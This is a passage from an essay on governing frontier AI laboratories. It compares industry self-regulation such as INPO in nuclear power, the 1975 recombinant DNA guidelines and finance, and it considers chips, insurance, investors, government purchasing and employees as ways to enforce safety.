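American nuclear operators built a much stronger system. In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20, many of them on loan from other operators, spent two weeks at the plant and another three or four weeks preparing and writing the report. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown.

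Operators had financial reasons to run their plants well, in addition to avoiding embarrassment. Their mutual insurer could see the grades and charged well-rated sites less. It also expected operators to belong to INPO or prove that they had equivalent oversight, and its board would probably have considered withdrawing cover from any that left INPO. The blogger Reddy also points out that every operator had to contribute to the cost of a major accident at any one plant, so each had a stake in how carefully the others ran theirs.

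Besides the insurer, operators faced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The operator's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC ordered a shutdown. An industry panel that INPO had convened then condemned the operator's restart plan. Several top executives lost their jobs, and other operators took INPO seriously after that.

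The nuclear industry's safety record improved greatly in these decades. The commission concluded that INPO appeared to have helped, but the NRC and the insurers were inspecting the same plants, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

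*Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) explains why other industries have found the nuclear industry's model hard to copy. The utilities served separate regions and competed little, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect. One accident had also threatened all of them. AI laboratories compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. The attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down, but it did little damage, and OpenAI's rivals could treat it as OpenAI's problem.

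New reactor companies are entering the nuclear industry with venture capital and unproven designs, which provides something like a test of Ellis's explanation. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. A second, Oklo, which has Altman's support, hoped to join. Some of the others thought it too early to commit, and most were years from running a plant, so they may yet join. But every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, and the newcomers, who are more like AI laboratories than utilities, have been slower to see the value of joining.

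The closest thing to INPO in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes every major frontier laboratory except xAI. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that the forum lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, by contrast has binding rules that the government must approve.

*Beyond Training* (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for governing deployed AI systems under each of four kinds of governance. Industry self-regulation without an independent certifier came out weakest, and was the only kind that blocked any mechanisms outright. It blocked three, all of which depend on a company proving something about its own systems, and such a proof means little unless someone independent verifies it. The rating follows partly from the definition, since an industry that hired independent auditors would fall outside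 this category.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, and use aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary initiatives can be important. But both industries also had a strong regulator. Results were worse in finance, where the regulator stepped back. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

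### What could play the part of grant money?

AI laboratories depend on others for chips, computing power, insurance, capital, sales and staff, and any of those others could make safety a condition of working with them. Some may have done so in private. There are few public examples, and several of them worked against restraint.

Chips are the closest equivalent to grants, because nobody can train a frontier model without them. The American government has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, so it can control who gets them. But it did this for national security and did not offer chips in exchange for better safety practices. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments might prevent companies that break safety rules from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips. A government would probably have to do it,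 because a chip maker that refuses a customer on its own loses the sale.

Cloud companies have passed up at least one chance to set conditions on the use of their computing power. Google lent computing power to Leahy and the Brown University students who copied GPT-2, and apparently did not ask them to keep the weights private. Microsoft did enforce a condition in September 2025, when it cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon. A customer can usually find another supplier. The big cloud companies also have little reason to slow the leading laboratories, because they own shares in those laboratories or train frontier models themselves.

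Insurance worked for INPO because nuclear operators had to have it. The Californian and New York laws on frontier AI do not require developers to insure against a catastrophe. A laboratory also can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to buy cover for a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies, which would leave them no reason to inspect those risks.

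Investors have shown their power most clearly at OpenAI. In November 2023 the non-profit board that controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors pressed for his return, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had not accused him of breaking a safety rule, so the episode did not directly test whether such a rule could be enforced. But the board was meant to put safety ahead of profit, and it could not uphold its decision when investors and employees opposed it. At Alphabet and Meta the founders control most of the votes, and shareholder proposals on the risks of AI have failed.

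The US government has used its purchasing power against a company's own limits on how its AI is used. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued and kept both limits. The government's willingness to drop a leading supplier over terms of use suggests that a government customer could also impose safety conditions if it wanted to.

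Employees have the best record of the six. The 2018 protest at Google led the company to give up weapons work for more than six years. Resignations have achieved less. Lawfare takes a recent series of them over safety as a sign that competitive pressure still prevails. Resignations can also add to that pressure. The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, partly out of concern for safety, created one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

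### Was 1975 really the stronger case?

The comparison may give the biologists too much credit. Their rules did not cover purely private work, and the dangers they guarded against never appeared. By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented hazard to public health. The rules also got lighter every few years, which made them fairly easy to obey. NIH never had to resist pressure from a large industry whose profitable product had turned out to be dangerous, but people who want limits on AI are preparing for that situation.

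Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, take the opposite view and credit the guidelines with four decades of successful self-regulation. They attribute this to scientists who were willing to pause exciting work and to talk openly with the press, the public and other disciplines, and they say nobody has replicated that openness since. The cases at Harvard and UCLA suggest that goodwill alone was not enough even then. NIH looked into the Harvard case only because an outside group got it to.

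Local law can cover private work, as it did for the biologists. Cambridge's 1977 ordinance applied to companies as well as universities, and Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local regulation around Boston enabled the commercial biotechnology industry instead of hindering it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so California can regulate them without waiting for Congress, and has begun to do so.

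The other challenge to the analogy is that AI should be easier to govern than biology. NIH had to send its guidelines to about 25,000 recipients, and almost any competent laboratory could do the experiments. INPO needed the cooperation of 26 utilities. There are even fewer frontier AI laboratories, and they depend on chips that only a few companies can make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that, if costs keep rising, only the richest companies and states will be able to afford frontier training. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, describes the AI slowdown as a collective action problem, but far fewer parties would have to agree in AI than in biology.

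This is a good argument that governments could regulate frontier training, but a weaker one that the laboratories could regulate themselves. A few large companies are easy to find and inspect, but they can also afford to fight a law they dislike, as some did in California in 2024. More companies can also reach each level of capability as it gets cheaper. Control over chips would let a government restrict the next large training run, but would give it very little control over a model that people have already downloaded.
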